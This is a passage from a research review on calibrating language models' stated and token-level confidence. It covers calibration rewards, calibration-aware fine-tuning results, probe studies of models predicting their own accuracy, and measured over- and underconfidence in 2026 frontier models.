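The experiments do not show whether the reward returns the probabilities of the answer's tokens to the base model's level of calibration. Damani and colleagues measured these probabilities only in the model rewarded solely for correctness, where they had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. They explain that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, after which the answer's tokens are nearly certain. The probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improves calibration measured from token probabilities and from agreement between samples, but their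 claim concerns the added supervised stage rather than the reward.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR from a single answer to a distribution over possible answers. A model trained this way could express both the 60% and the 40% in one reply.

### Fine-tuning on known answers

The calibration of token probabilities can recover when the training loss applies to them directly. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. Their basic method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), minimises the log loss on the correct letter. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference here, so the CFT results come from ordinary supervised tuning.

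A second version, RCFT, keeps the penalty but also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy. On every pass through the data, the researchers sort the questions into bins by the model's confidence and measure the accuracy in each bin. The penalty then pulls the model's confidence on each question towards the accuracy in that question's bin.

The two versions correspond to two theoretical regimes, which Xiao and colleagues separate by the highest accuracy a model can have with no calibration error. Below that threshold, in the "calibratable" regime, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are too accurate to be perfectly calibrated, so a developer has to trade accuracy against calibration.

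By definition, the threshold is the accuracy of the most accurate calibrated model, so no model above it can be calibrated. It is less clear whether real models cross it. A model that gets 85% of questions right would have an ECE of zero if it always gave its chosen option a probability of 85%. The threshold must therefore depend on what a particular network and training method can reach, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find it.

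The table gives results on 2,000 held-out questions from the same three collections as the training questions.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy, before → CFT → RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-8B (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% → 64% → 83% |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% → 66% → 85% |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% → 65% → 83% |
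| Vicuna-7B (listed as RLHF) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% → 45% → 60% |

CFT removed most of the calibration error in every model and slightly raised accuracy. Scores on tests of general chat quality changed little. This is good evidence that overconfidence after DPO is reversible, at least for multiple-choice questions. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because Vicuna's developers describe Vicuna as a supervised model trained on ChatGPT conversations.

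CFT's advantage over temperature scaling depends on the measure. On these questions, temperature scaling had the lower error for all four models when the researchers counted the model's confidence in all the options instead of only its first choice. On ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions, CFT did better on that measure for three of the four. It also cut the usual ECE there from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07. But ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice, so the test does not show whether calibration improves when a model answers in its own words.

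RCFT had higher accuracy and a higher ECE than CFT, which fits the idea of a trade-off. However, a gain of 17 to 23 points from 3,000 questions is surprisingly large, and on ARC-Challenge RCFT was not meaningfully more accurate than CFT. Overlap between the training and test questions could explain this. If so, the higher accuracy would not mean that the model was more capable, and the comparison would be weak evidence of where the threshold lies.

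In CFT, training with log loss on suitable questions recalibrated the answer probabilities that preference tuning had made too sharp. This supports the explanation that training objectives cause the overconfidence, as does Xie, Liu and Yao's result for supervised tuning.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A model can lower its calibration error without learning to recognise its errors. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn from such training. The researchers trained each of ten open models, most of them chat-tuned, to predict its own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it, where accuracy is the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. They did this with LoRA adapters and a probe, a simple formula that converts the network's internal state into a single number.

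Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics held out from the training data. Part of this increase may come from using a probe instead of a stated percentage.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 97% and each of the other three 1%. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A prediction based on consistency would therefore be high when the model is confidently wrong, which is the kind of error a user most needs to know about.

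On medical questions from held-out specialties, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were often far too high when the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which were similar to the harder multiplications and easy sums in the training questions, while the medical and science tests covered new topics. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and science, the predictions tracked consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tended to track consistency more and accuracy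 less as the questions became less similar to the training data.

Calibration rewards carry over only partly to new tasks, possibly because they teach a model to base its confidence on how consistently it answers. Consistency is a useful guide because a capable model usually gives right answers more consistently than wrong ones. But Huang and colleagues found that chat models also repeat many of their confident errors. A model that relied on consistency would be confident in those errors, even if it looked well calibrated on its training questions.

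*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found a similar weakness in confidence measures that involved no special training. On 456 invented questions that depended on a definition missing from the prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence and the disagreement among ten samples only weakly predicted its errors, each with an AUROC of about 0.62.

The experiment by Yax and colleagues does not directly test RLCR, because their models answered without reasoning, the confidence came from a probe instead of words, and the adapted networks could no longer answer questions. Reasoning about a particular answer might expose an error that a prediction made beforehand would miss. Researchers could test this by checking whether RLCR lowers a model's stated confidence in errors that it repeats on nearly every attempt, in subjects far from its training data.

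### Signs of calibration training in 2026 models

It is unclear whether commercial developers use calibration rewards. The published experiments used small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' reports on recent models. The remaining evidence is how commercial models behave.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had several models guess who wrote a text and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were generally underconfident, and named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1% of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time.

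Other models also remain overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on matching three written answers to their authors. Three of the models, including Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4, did about as well as guessing but stated average confidences of 73% to 88%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that already runs on users' devices and found that its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100. These confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.47, so they did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

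These differences suggest that developers treat confidence differently, but they don't show how. A proper scoring rule penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so training with such a reward, if it succeeds, should not produce figures as low as the Claude models' on a familiar task. But guessing who wrote a text may be very unlike anything in their training, and a developer could get the same caution from supervised examples or from rewards for declining to answer.
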